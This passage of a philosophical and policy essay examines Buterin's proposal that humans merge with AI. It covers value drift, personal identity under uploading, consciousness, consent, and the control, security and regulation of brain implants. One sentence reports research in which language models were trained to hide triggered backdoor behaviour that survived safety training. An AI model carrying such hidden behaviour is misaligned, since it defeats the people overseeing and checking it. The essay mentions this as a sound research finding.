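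That is a good argument against freezing values, but a weaker one for trusting an implant. Earlier changes spread through millions of separate minds over decades, so opponents had time to object and later generations could reverse mistakes. The changes people now admire also came about at least partly through reasons the other side could hear and answer. A software update could make a whole population more tolerant overnight, but it could just as easily make them less tolerant.

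Leaving people as they are might not protect human values. Many who fear AI argue that even a small difference between its values and ours would produce a worthless future once the AI had enough power. In "An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also applies between humans. Two people who agree about everyday life might want very different worlds after long reflection and with the power to build them. In an earlier essay, "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021), he doubted that there is always one answer to what a person would want with full information, since it may depend on the order in which they learn things. If he is right, unaugmented humans could also come to care about things that people today would reject, and the test for growth will sometimes give two answers. The test would still identify the plainer cases, such as a person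 whose kindness disappears after an operation. For the rest, the fair comparison is between the drift that merging would add and the drift that would happen anyway.

People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. On the forum LessWrong, the user cousin_it answered Buterin's proposal with the medical maxim "first do no harm". Applied to augmentation, the maxim puts the burden on whoever wants to alter a working mind. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord shifted the burden to opponents of enhancement in "The Reversal Test" (2006). They argue that people often oppose raising human intelligence out of attachment to the status quo. Under their test, anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering intelligence would be bad must explain why the present level is best.

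Bostrom and Ord's reversal test works well against the claim that more intelligence must make people less humane, since nobody proposes making people less intelligent to protect their compassion. It works less well against worries about value drift. A person who values kindness will naturally think it bad to become less kind, and may also think it bad to become so kind that she can't refuse anyone. This isn't status quo bias, because she is judging by her current values, as everyone must. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the risks and costs of a change can be a good reason not to make it. Someone can want more intelligence and still object to a device that might also make them indifferent. The test therefore defeats a general hostility to enhancement, but cousin_it's maxim remains sensible for any implant whose effects on motivation are unknown.

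### Safeguards and their limits

Making every change reversible is the obvious protection, but it would be hard to do. Stimulators are a helpful precedent because doctors can adjust or remove them, and patients can switch them off. The passion for Johnny Cash went away when the stimulation stopped. But *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, an interview study of patients and family caregivers, reports that some personality changes disappeared within a few months and others remained. Values learned from an AI would be even harder to remove, since switching it off doesn't erase the effects of ten years of its advice. A person also has to want to change back, and someone whose concern for strangers has faded has lost the main reason for wanting it restored.

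Trial periods could help with that if the device turned itself off at the end and stayed off until its owner asked for it again. Leentjens's patient made his choice in roughly this way. A trial also partly answers Paul's objection, because the person has had the experience before deciding and may remember it. They might not remember it well, however, if the augmented mind had thoughts that the ordinary one cannot hold. Trials are also bad at detecting slow drift. A push of a thousandth per day adds up to only 0.03 after a month, which no questionnaire would pick up.

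People can also ask others to watch them for changes. In the study by Merner and colleagues, most patients and their partners gave broadly similar ratings. But in the study by Scharfenort and colleagues, patients and their relatives gave different ratings of the patients' agreeableness, the trait that includes empathy and helpfulness, and the patients' reports alone would have missed what the relatives saw. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* describes the same worry among scientists who work on stimulators that adjust themselves to the patient's brain signals, which is that some patients may not understand or accept that their mental state is harming them. These stimulators are the nearest thing yet to an implant that both reads from and writes to the brain. Warnings are a poor substitute for an observer, given how little they helped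 the people in Naaman's experiments. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to an AI, so that he knows the idea began with him. Merged people could similarly record what they care about before each upgrade and have someone else hold the record.

Outside checks also have weaknesses. If everyone merges using similar devices, the observers' values may change along with those of the people they observe. Even an observer who hasn't changed can report only that someone is different. One caregiver said that a man had begun to cry at films after his operation, and that he had never been like that before. His family could see that he had changed, but they could not tell from his crying whether he had lost some composure or gained some tenderness.

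## Whether the augmented being is still the same person, and still human

A man who starts crying at films after brain surgery has changed, but his family still recognizes him as the same person. Merging could change someone much more. Chips might take over parts of the brain, or a copy might run without a brain, and at some point the person who agreed to merge might no longer exist. Merging would then fail to protect even survival, the most basic of the goods Buterin wants it to secure.

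Whether a person survives merging is a separate question from whether the result is human. If uploading works as its supporters hope, a person survives as a being that isn't an animal of any species. A newborn baby, on the other hand, is human but doesn't continue an earlier person's life. Neither survival nor being human is enough to show that the future keeps what human primacy protects, since people can have both and still stop caring about the victims of a flood in the next valley.

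### What it takes to live on

When a wife says that her husband is a different man since his operation, she usually means that his character has changed. Philosophers of personal identity ask the stricter question of whether the man before the operation and the man after it are one person or two. If they are two, the man before the operation should expect to die rather than recover.

On a bodily account, a person lives as long as their body does. Eric Olson defends one version in *The Human Animal* (1997), in which a person is a living organism and lasts until that organism dies. Others think only the brain matters. If surgeons moved the water manager's brain into another body, most people would expect her to wake up in the new one.

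Psychological accounts go back to John Locke and tie survival to memory and character. Derek Parfit gave an unusually exact version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He counts two stages of a life as strongly connected if they are joined by at least half as many direct links, such as memories, intentions and beliefs, as normally connect a person from one day to the next. Two stages are continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from the age of six, but she remembers being 50, at 50 she remembered being 20, and at 20 she remembered being six. Most versions add that the chain must not split, because one person can't be two different people.

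Parfit came to think that people are wrong to care so much about identity. He imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body, with each half retaining all his memories and character. The two people who wake up can't both be him, since they are different people, and neither has a better claim to be him, so he no longer exists. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that he had lived, and Parfit argued that the survival of the other half can't make the outcome as bad as death. He concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which a person can have with two future people at once.

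Applied to the water manager, these views give different answers as the technology becomes more drastic.

| What happens to her | Bodily account | Psychological continuity | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An implant adds to her memory | She lives on | She lives on | Nothing important is lost |
| Chips gradually replace all her neurons | She probably dies, at no clear moment | She lives on if memory and character carry over | As good as survival, so far as they carry over |
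| A computer runs a copy of her scanned brain | She dies if the scan destroys her brain, and otherwise stays behind | The copy is her only if it has no rival | About as good as survival, even with several copies |

A single memory implant is therefore not much of a threat on any of these views. But few people who want to keep up with AI would stop at one. In *The Future of the Mind*, a short statement for Edge, Schneider imagines someone who adds a chip for working memory, years later adds another that connects her to the internet, and keeps going. Schneider asks when this person stops being herself.

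### Schneider's argument and the gradual reply

In *Should You Merge With A.I.?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) imagines a future in which a shop in Manhattan is about to offer Merge, a product that enhances all of a customer's mental functions over five years and transfers them to the cloud. She argues that before buying it, customers need to know their essential properties, meaning whatever they cannot lose without ceasing to exist, and that knowingly giving one up would be tantamount to suicide.

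Her difficulty is that both leading accounts of personal identity give reasons to refuse Merge. On the first, a person survives through continuity of memory and personality, which a radical enough change to either could break, and on the second, a person survives only if the brain does, and Merge replaces it. A customer might die without anybody noticing, because the being that came home would remember her childhood and answer to her name.

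Supporters of merging usually reply that the change can be gradual. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain a little at a time with a simulation that does the same work. The patient notices no difference at any stage. Bodies already replace most of their matter over the years, and we don't think the person has died. Supporters argue that if replacing one neuron doesn't kill the patient, then neither does replacing the next, and so on to the last.

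But the same reasoning would prove that a man who loses his hair one strand at a time never goes bald. Schneider told The Next Web (2019) that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", but that any line, whether at 15% or 75% of the brain, seems arbitrary. She credits the point to Parfit, who drew a different conclusion. He thought that in the middle of such a series, even if we knew everything that had happened to the brain and mind, there would be no further fact about whether the person had survived. If he is right, there is no unseen point at which the person ceases to exist, and a customer who has had 40% of her brain replaced should ask how much of her memory and character remains.

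Moravec's patient is also a poor model for merging, because his surgeon preserves exactly what each part of the brain did, while Merge is supposed to make the mind work differently. Upgrading slowly protects an enhanced person's continuity better than their connectedness. Suppose that each year of upgrades preserves 95% of the remaining direct links between the water manager and the woman who received the first implant. Each year's self is strongly connected to the last, so continuity holds. But after 14 years, fewer than half the original links remain (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and after 60 years about 5% do.

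Ordinary ageing wears away such links too, and a woman of 80 has lost many that joined her to her teenage self. Merging might only speed up this loss, or it might slow it if the implant preserved her memories. Gradual change seems to answer the fear of sudden death, provided the chips can do what neurons do, but not the fear of becoming someone who would hold little interest for one's present self. Parfit accepted that connectedness comes in degrees and that people may reasonably care less about selves to whom they are weakly connected.

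### When there are two of her

Copying raises a problem that slow replacement avoids. Suppose a technician scans the water manager's brain without damaging it and starts a copy in a computer. The manager then drives to work. The copy remembers sitting down for the scan and also expects to go to work, but it can't be her, because she still exists outside the computer.

Suppose next that the scan had destroyed her brain. The copy would be the same as before, and it is hard to see how her death could turn it into her. A defender of psychological continuity can say that she survives as long as there is only one successor, but then her survival depends on events that seem to have nothing to do with her, such as whether someone in another building starts a second copy. Bernard Williams raised this kind of objection in the 1950s. Parfit accepted that identity could depend on such trivial facts,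 and took this as more evidence that identity isn't what matters.

People who expect to survive uploading often think of the mind as a program, which can move between computers as a file does. Schneider answers that a program is a list of instructions, as abstract as an equation, whereas minds exist in space and time and cause things to happen. This objection works better against the literal claim that the mind is a program than against the idea behind it. People who hope to be uploaded want to be the program as it runs on a particular machine, and a running program does take time, use electricity and cause things to happen. However, two machines running the same program are two things, so the problem of the copies comes back.

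Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, a little over half of those who considered the question leaned towards death, and a little over a quarter towards survival. Far more respondents favoured a psychological account of identity than a biological one, so some of them presumably doubted that an emulation would be continuous with the original person in the right way, or that it would have a mind at all.

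Buterin's claim that uploaded people could protect themselves with backups depends on whether a restored backup is the same person. If the water manager dies in a fire and a technician starts last night's backup, Parfit would say that she has lost little more than a day's memories. On a bodily account she is dead, even if the backup comforts her family and helps the water board. On either view, backups would make a society very hard to wipe out. Buterin presents them as protection for individuals, but he does not discuss in his essay whether they would make any member of that society safer.

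In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar treats uploading as a bet that people can assess without first settling the theory. If there is a real chance that the upload has no mind, a healthy person with other good ways to improve her life risks everything for an extra benefit. The bet looks better to someone who is already dying. The Nation reports that Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies, and if the procedure fails he will have lost little beyond the fee. But a programme that requires people to keep pace with machines would need them to upload while they are still healthy, which Agar advises against.

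### If the upload feels nothing

All of this assumes that the copy is conscious. In an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider writes that if microchips can't support consciousness, someone who replaced the parts of their brain responsible for it with chips would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like the earlier self but experiences nothing. She told Nautilus that an uploaded person wouldn't be conscious, and that uploading would be "not a route to digital immortality but suicide". Her 2019 essay treats the question as open, which fits the evidence better, since nobody knows why the brain's activity feels like anything.

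A person could try to avoid the danger by leaving the conscious parts of the brain alone and adding chips elsewhere, but Schneider points out that her conscious thinking would still be slow. Neuroscientists suspect that consciousness depends partly on attention and working memory, which handle only about four chunks of information at a time. If those systems have to stay biological, everything the chips produce must still pass through them before she can consider it.

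Chalmers has given the best-known argument that a faithful replacement for the brain would be conscious. In a 1995 paper, he asked what would happen to a person's experience if her neurons were replaced one by one with chips that had the same function. Her experience might vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary. It might instead fade, so that halfway through she sees dull pink while sincerely insisting that she sees bright red, even though her reasoning is intact. Chalmers found both possibilities hard to believe and concluded that her experience would stay the same. The argument is good, but it rests on a judgement of plausibility. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, among others, thinks that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case copying the brain's computations would not be enough. In their essay on enhancement, Gordon and Seth conclude that implants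 raise fundamental questions about conscious selfhood.

A trial could not settle whether a patient had become a zombie either. If the chips do exactly what the neurons did, they also produce the same speech, so a patient who felt nothing would give the same interview as one who still had feelings. Friends and doctors would have no way to notice the difference, though they have at least some chance of noticing the other risks of merging.

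If uploads are not conscious, they fail the test of survival on any account worth caring about, including Parfit's, since he assumed that the survivor would have experiences. The other goods would be lost too, because a society of unconscious uploads could keep elections, a free press and a generous policy towards flooded valleys without any of it benefiting its citizens. Schneider fears a larger version of this loss, in which unconscious AIs replace biological minds and no one is left to experience the universe. Buterin has worried that competition among uploads might favour the less conscious ones. But if uploads are not conscious at all, as Schneider thinks possible, consciousness is lost during uploading, before any competition starts.

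### Whether humanity needs to stay human

Humanity can survive even though every individual dies. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead by 2130, but people don't call that extinction, because their children and grandchildren will have replaced them. So even if uploading killed everyone who tried it, the uploads might still continue humanity as children do. Whether they would depends on what "humanity" means.

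On the most literal reading, human primacy was meant to protect a species. In July 2026, the philosopher Émile Torres argued in The Nation that uploaded people would not belong to ours, but to a new species of "digital posthumans". They would have no bodies and would not age, and they could share memories and personality traits instantly, until the boundaries between them dissolved into a kind of hive mind. Torres objects to technology that replaces the human condition instead of improving it, but not to technology in the body as such, and mentions pacemakers, cochlear implants and the electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease.

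Torres is surely right that an upload is not a *Homo sapiens*. "New species" is a loose description, though, since biologists usually define animal species by descent and interbreeding, and software neither descends nor interbreeds in the ordinary sense. The hive mind is a guess about design, because an upload could keep its memories private, and a law could require that. Still, if even half of these differences came about, uploading everyone would end the human species, whatever else it preserved.

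Species membership is also easy to determine for people with implants, because it doesn't depend on the mind. The water manager with a chip in every lobe is still a human being, and her children will be born without chips. She would count as human even if the implant had removed all her concern for other people, so species membership alone can't be what Buterin admires.

### Human nature and dignity

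In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of humans that come from their genes rather than their environment. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes his claim that people share an essential quality, "Factor X", which entitles every one of them to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. Fukuyama located Factor X in how reason, language, emotion and other traits work together, not in any one of them. He therefore feared that engineers who improved one trait might damage whatever makes people equal, and that some people might then seem to deserve more rights than others.

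Fukuyama's definition fits genetic engineering better than merging, because an implant doesn't change anyone's genes. But an implant can change the emotions and reasoning that he thought made up Factor X, so his followers would have to worry about merging too.

Bostrom replies that dignity has two senses and that posthumans could have it in both. The first is moral status, a right to a basic level of respect. Western societies have extended that status to men without property, to women and to people who are not white, and he sees no sign that including one group has pushed another out. He would extend it to all who need it, "flesh or silicon". The second is a kind of excellence, which some people already have more of than others and enhanced people might have more of still. He answers critics who cite *Brave New World* by saying that its citizens are not enhanced, since their rulers have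 deliberately stunted them. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might already regard modern people, with their telephones and supermarkets, as posthuman.

Bostrom's history of moral progress is encouraging, but it may not carry over to superintelligent people. In the cases he lists, people with power came to recognize those without it. With merged humans, the newcomers would hold the power, and unenhanced people would depend on them for continued recognition. Bostrom does respond to the most extreme version of this fear, that posthumans would enslave or slaughter everyone else. He notes that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10%, but they don't, because well-organized societies have laws against such things. He also expects a continuous range of enhancements that wouldn't divide people neatly into two groups.

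That answer depends on nobody becoming too powerful for the law to restrain. Bostrom makes an exception for beings so enhanced that one of them, or a small group, could take over the planet. In his view, whoever creates or becomes such a being must make sure it has humane inclinations, and he would ask the programmer of a superintelligence to make a strong case that launching it is safer than the alternative. Buterin wants some humans to become superintelligent, so the exception applies to the later stages of merging he proposes. Bostrom's relaxed view of enhancement covers the memory chip and perhaps the next few upgrades.

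### A human way of life

Agar objects to radical enhancement, which he defines in *Humanity's End* and later in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) as improving people's important abilities far beyond what humans can now reach. Moderate enhancement improves them to levels within or close to current human limits. He argues, without appealing to a mysterious essence, that much of what people value depends on the kind of beings they are, so experiences worth having for a human may be worth little to a radically enhanced mind, and vice versa.

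Sport illustrates the idea. A weekend jogger can imagine running a marathon in a little over two hours, because she knows how tired legs and the last mile feel. She can't imagine much about running it in four minutes, and she isn't impressed that cars can cover the distance in under two hours. Friendship, parenthood and craft may work similarly. A father who could predict everything his daughter would say for the next year might be an excellent guardian, but he might no longer enjoy talking to her.

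Agar claims that humans have good reason not to exchange their own lives for posthuman ones, even if those lives aren't bad, much as someone might refuse to become a contented dolphin. A critic can answer that hunter-gatherers had the same reason to refuse literacy and cities, and would have been wrong to refuse. This objection has some force against a ban on slow change. But the move from hunting camps to cities took hundreds of generations, and modern people still fall in love, quarrel with their brothers and bury their dead. Agar worries about changes large enough to put those experiences out of reach. He can't say exactly where such changes begin, which is a weakness, but no greater than the lack of an exact boundary between bald and not bald.

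Agar's distinction raises another problem for Buterin. Moderate enhancement would leave people recognizably human, but they could not keep up with a mind a thousand times faster. Enhancement strong enough to let them keep up is radical by Agar's definition. So unless something else slows the machines down, merging that is moderate enough to preserve a human way of life is too little for Buterin's purpose.

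### Whether Buterin's reason also covers AIs

Buterin calls humanity "the brightest star" because of its effort to care about the good. He is therefore defending a moral capacity rather than humans as a species or a way of life. His contrast with cats confirms that biology has little to do with it, since cats are also mammals but lack that capacity.

Augmented humans can meet Buterin's standard. If the water manager still worries about whether she is treating the villages fairly, and changes the plan when she finds that she isn't, she has what he admires, however much hardware has been added to her. An upload has it too, if an upload can care about anything. Buterin's reason for valuing humans therefore supports merging better than Fukuyama's or Agar's would. It also lets him fairly reply to Torres that humanity would keep what made it worth admiring even after leaving its species behind.

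But an AI could pass in the same way. Suppose a company builds an AI, with no human in it, that tries to find out what is good, notices its own mistakes and corrects its conduct even when doing so sets back its other goals. By Buterin's standard, it would be another bright star, and would even outrank the merged townspeople who have dulled their concern for strangers. Buterin wrote that humans are the one such thing "that we know about", which leaves room for others. Bostrom openly accepts this conclusion when he says that dignity depends on what beings are and can become, not on their pedigree.

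Buterin could argue that a machine only imitates concern, perhaps because earnest effort requires feeling and machines feel nothing. This would exclude the AI, but if the reason is that chips can't feel, it would also exclude the upload at the end of his own path. He could also argue that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably cares about the good. That is true and important, but it is an objection about risk, and it would no longer apply if somebody found out how. Humans aren't guaranteed to care about the good either, and an ambitious person who is a thousand times faster than everyone else may be as dangerous as an equally fast machine.

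In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested another trait, the drive that keeps rich people working, and said one could argue that it is fundamental to being human. This explains why he dislikes the life of a pet. But a restless, ambitious AI would have plenty of that drive, and the many people who prefer leisure are no less human.

If a caring AI and a caring hybrid have the same virtues, Buterin needs another reason to call a future run by hybrids a success and one run by AIs a replacement. He might appeal to how each future comes about.

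### Continuity, consent and participation

Continuity is one possible reason to favor merged people over independent AIs. Merged people would be people who already exist, with friends, promises and plans, and a future that belongs to them is better for them than one that belongs to strangers. An independent AI, however kind, would not be a continuation of any existing person. This difference is real for people who merge by implant but less certain for uploads, because if personal identity depends on the body, an upload is a stranger too.

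Continuity also establishes little about humanity as a whole. Every generation leaves the world to different people, and parents don't usually feel that their children have replaced them in a sinister way. Children inherit a culture, but AIs do too, since, as Buterin told Wiblin, they learn from terabytes of human writing. However, parents also know their children for years and have some influence over how they turn out, and people might not have that relationship with an AI.

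Consent explains more. In one hypothetical world, people choose over three centuries to upload themselves, and the last few flesh-and-blood humans die peacefully in old age. In another, an AI kills everyone in an afternoon and later, out of regret, fills the same computers with the same sorts of minds. The two worlds look alike from then on, but nearly everyone would call only the second one a catastrophe. Schneider makes a related point when she says that the future of the mind should be a cultural and individual decision, not one for AI companies to settle.

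Yet people could also consent to be succeeded by AIs, for instance by having fewer children and leaving the planet to machines they admired, so consent alone doesn't distinguish merging from replacement. Consent to merging may also be hard to get. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in The Nation, warns that those who decline to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Someone who accepts an implant on those terms has agreed under something like duress. Those who refuse will have to live in a world that the others run, without having agreed to it.

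The most promising basis for saying that the future stays in human hands is unbroken participation, meaning that those alive at each stage take a real part in deciding the next and can still stop or correct it. This requires more than consent, which may be given only once. It fits Buterin's phrase "meaningful agency" better than any criterion based on brains or species, and it explains why he dislikes the Culture, where humans have no part in the decisions. It also rules out a sudden takeover by an AI, even a benevolent one.

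Participation has to mean more than formal approval, or a water manager who approves three options chosen by her AI would meet the standard. The standard also favours merging less than Buterin might hope, because people could stay in charge without it. They could admit AIs to their decisions in stages, as countries have extended the vote to new groups, and keep the power to reverse each step until they had good reason to trust the AIs. For example, a country might keep its people in charge of the change by letting an AI help run its reservoirs for thirty years before giving it a say over taxes. Merging would fail the standard if a country's citizens all took an implant in one winter because their neighbours had, since they would have lost control of the decision even if every mind there had begun as human.

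## Who controls the implants and who can get them

People can stop or correct a change to their own minds only if they control the device that causes it. A brain implant needs software, spare parts and doctors, and its owner usually depends on one company for most of them. A few companies that supplied millions of merged people would hold the sort of power that Buterin wants to keep dispersed. Power could also concentrate among the people who get implants first, even if every owner fully controlled their own device.

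### What a maker or an intruder could do

Anyone with access to an implant's signals can try to learn things the owner would rather keep private. In 2025, Stanford researchers decoding inner speech found that their system sometimes picked up numbers that participants were silently counting and had not meant to communicate. They added a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", and the decoder ignored inner speech until the user thought it. The system recognized the phrase more than 98% of the time. A password like this prevents accidental disclosures, but the company that writes the software can remove it. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Understanding the BCI stack* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 panel whose speakers warned that companies could also combine neural data with machine learning to predict and manipulate behaviour.

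A maker can also change the decoder, for example by biasing the language model that helps it choose between similar sentences. Suppose a man who cannot speak tries to say "Call Dr Marsh", and his signals fit those words twice as well as "Call Dr Marks". If the language model gives both names equal probability, the implant says "Marsh". If Dr Marks has paid the maker to make his name three times as probable in the model, "Marks" scores 1 × 3 against 2 × 1 for "Marsh", and the implant says "Marks". Erler and Müller raise a similar worry about AI advisers, which a company could design to favour its business partners.

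The man would notice the wrong name, but he might not notice a letter that came out slightly warmer or more deferential than he intended. He might also blame himself. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes interviews with nine BCI users, who tended to take responsibility for the device's errors. One got cross with himself after a wrong command because he assumed he had not concentrated properly. People who react this way would be slow to suspect that someone had tampered with the software.

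An intruder can do more with an implant that stimulates the brain. In 2018, Eduard Marin and colleagues at the Belgian university KU Leuven worked out the wireless protocol of a widely used neurostimulator and found that it neither encrypted messages nor checked who had sent them. Someone near the patient with the right equipment could have sent it commands. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack on a patient. Few criminals would have a motive while the users are mostly ill people with simple devices, but more would if the users included people as powerful as finance ministers.

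Uploaded people would have the least protection. The Nation asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on. The owner could pause, copy or delete an upload, and the upload could not physically leave.

### When the company stops

Implant makers have so far done the most harm without malice, by withdrawing support for their devices. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold the Argus II, a retinal implant with 60 electrodes that let some blind people see simple shapes in black and white. One user could make out a singer on a stage and the stripes of a crosswalk. Powell and Zhou (2026), in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, report that the company began phasing the device out in 2019 and paused all technical support in 2020, which left some users blind again. The implant can also fail without warning. According to Science Friday, Barbara Campbell had used hers for four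 years when she heard three beeps while changing trains in the New York subway, and the patches of light and dark she had been seeing disappeared.

Second Sight's finances explain why it gave up. About 350 people received the implant in nearly a decade, although the company had hoped for 2,000 within five years. Those sales brought in about $32 million, or roughly $90,000 a patient, against nearly $300 million in investment and grants. No business can maintain 350 people's implants for life on that income. What was left of the company merged with another firm and re-emerged as Cortigent, which is testing an implant in the visual cortex. A popular implant for healthy people would bring in far more money, so its maker would be less likely to fail, but it might still stop supporting old models, as profitable phone makers do.

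Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, lost an implant that was working well. She had received it in a trial run by the company NeuroVista, and it predicted her seizures and warned her in time to take medication. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, in *The New Yorker*, says that she lived happily with it for three years, until her neurologist told her in 2013 that NeuroVista had run out of money and the device would have to come out. The battery was designed to last only three years, according to the Star-Telegram, and the company's collapse left no obvious replacement. "I would've done anything to keep it," she told researchers.

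She agreed to have the implant removed, though ethicists often describe the removal as against her will. Her doctors let her keep it as long as they could, but an infection or a broken wire would have left her with a dangerous object in her head and nobody to repair it, so she had no good alternative. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed one participant over six years and found that she felt more capable and more continuous with herself while she had the implant, and suffered lasting distress after losing it. They call the case possible evidence that the removal infringed her rights. This is a single case, and patients respond differently. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a study of patients in the first human trial of such a device, one said of it "it was me, it became me", while another had the opposite response.

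A merged person who felt as Leggett did would be a captive customer. If her memory for names, her job and half her friendships depended on an implant, the company would know that she would pay almost any yearly fee to keep the implant running.

Zhao and Lin note that ethicists and regulators have focused on whether people give valid consent when they join a trial, and much less on whether that consent still justifies removing the implant later. Bassil and Jongsma (2025), in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, list three possible outcomes when a trial ends: surgeons remove the device, the participant keeps it with continued support, or it stays in the head switched off. Zhao and Lin argue that a participant who agrees in advance to removal can't know what living with the device will be like, so her agreement should not be enough to justify removing it years later if she has come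 to depend on it. They want researchers to ask again at intervals, and to let people leave a study without giving up the implant. They point out that the Chinese province of Hubei lists a price for removing an invasive BCI, 3,139 yuan, but has no matching arrangement for keeping one.

These are sensible rules, but a right to keep an implant is of little use to a patient who can't get batteries for it. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, find a gap in the rules on what sponsors owe participants after a trial ends. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes how the gap affects patients. Insurers can refuse to pay for maintaining an experimental device, and manufacturers can stop making compatible parts. A government could require each manufacturer to set aside money for lifelong repairs before the first operation, and to hand its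 designs to someone else if it closes. That would raise prices and discourage small companies, which would hurt patients still waiting for a first device.

### What open source can do

Buterin's remedy is for a security-minded open-source movement to lead the development of BCIs. People with diabetes have already tried something similar. Starting in 2015, some shared free software that linked a glucose sensor to an insulin pump and adjusted the dose automatically, years before many could buy such a system. A randomized trial published in 2022 found that the approach improved blood sugar control. However, the early versions worked only with old pumps that had a security flaw, which let the software send them commands and would have let an attacker do so too.

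Open code helps protect an implant's owner. Independent engineers can read it and look for a decoder that favours Dr Marks. If they can also convert the published code into exactly the same file that runs on the device, they can check that the maker hasn't installed something else. And if the owner holds the key that authorizes updates, the maker can't change the decoder without the owner's consent. Attackers can read open code too, but secrecy is not much of a defence, since the Leuven team found its flaws in a closed system.

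All of this assumes that the chip does what its designers say. A chip could report that it is running the published code while running something else. *Trust Everything*, an essay on verifiable computing, explains that a few manufacturers have released the design kits needed for fully open chips, but only down to a feature size of 130 nanometres, about where closed hardware was 20 years ago. A faster-growing group of projects publishes a chip's logic but not its physical layout. This lets outsiders find mistakes in the design, but they can't confirm that the factory followed it.

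Old chips may be good enough for part of an implant's work. To move a cursor with 1,000 electrodes, the simplest decoder multiplies 1,000 numbers by two sets of weights every 20 milliseconds, or 100,000 multiplications a second. A chip from 2005 could do that easily, although it would use more power and heat the surrounding tissue more than a newer one. A large AI model needs billions of operations for every word it produces. The owner could therefore run the decoder, but not the AI model, on hardware that outsiders have largely checked.

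Publishing that AI would help, because anyone with enough computers could keep running it after its maker lost interest. But people still wouldn't know what it will do, because a model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Merging is supposed to let people keep up with more advanced models, which would presumably be even harder to check.

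Encryption has a similar limit. Harry Halpin of Nym Technologies, a privacy company, told the panel that decentralized encryption should protect neural data, and the panel considered encryption and real user control more reliable than corporate promises. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading signals on their way to a data centre, but the data centre normally has to decrypt them before a model can use them. Methods exist for computing on data while it stays encrypted, but they are far too slow for a large model constantly exchanging signals with a brain.

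Software cannot replace a battery or treat an infection. The panel also heard that makers keep some firmware and medical devices closed for safety reasons, including rules on electromagnetic interference. Regulators have difficulty certifying an implant that its owner may freely modify, because the modified version is not the one they tested. Open designs might still have helped Argus II users by allowing another company to make spare parts, but that company would have needed money from elsewhere to do so.

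An open-source movement can also become concentrated. Ethereum's programs are open source, yet one came to dominate the network. If most merged people used the same free decoder, a single bad update could reach all of them, though they could inspect it and return to the old version. Openness makes it easier to leave a bad supplier. It helps most against secret changes to simple software, and least against the loss of a surgeon or the influence of a brilliant AI.

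### What the law protects

In November 2025, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted what Zhao and Lin call the world's first recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UNESCO asks governments to protect mental integrity and freedom of thought, require clear consent, and discourage employers from using the technology to monitor productivity. It also advises against non-medical use in children. The recommendation is not legally binding, but lawmakers often borrow wording from such texts for later laws.

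At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Their definitions differ. Colorado covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so the law might not cover a firm that uses the data only to read a customer's mood. California includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, while Connecticut does not. California excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, such as a guess about someone's mood based on their typing.

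Chile went further by amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and found that he could not access his own recordings without a paid licence, while the company kept them in its cloud. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine whether the device met Chilean rules. The case shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company, at least when the remedy is to delete data.

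Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who co-chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's text, wants the law to recognize a right to "cognitive liberty". In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) she argues that this right should cover mental privacy, freedom of thought and control over one's own brain. She wants to act early because employers and technology companies are already collecting brain data, and such habits are hard to undo.

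Anna Wexler, who studies consumer neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, is more sceptical and has criticized ethicists for taking exaggerated claims about these devices at face value. Erler and Müller cite a 2020 paper by Wexler and Iris McCall for the view that the most pressing problem with consumer headsets is that companies misrepresent what the headsets do for people. If so, ordinary consumer law already addresses the main harm, and a special law on brain data may even help the sellers by implying that their products can read minds, when a person's search history reveals more about them than a cheap headset does.

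The two sides are closer than they seem. In a 2024 paper with Patrick Magee and Marcello Ienca, Farahany argued that the law should protect any bodily data that companies use to infer mental states, including heart rate and eye movements. On this view, the inference matters more than the organ the data came from, which is also the best reason to doubt that neural data alone needs its own rules. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, whose view Zhao and Lin discuss, thinks existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the core threats.

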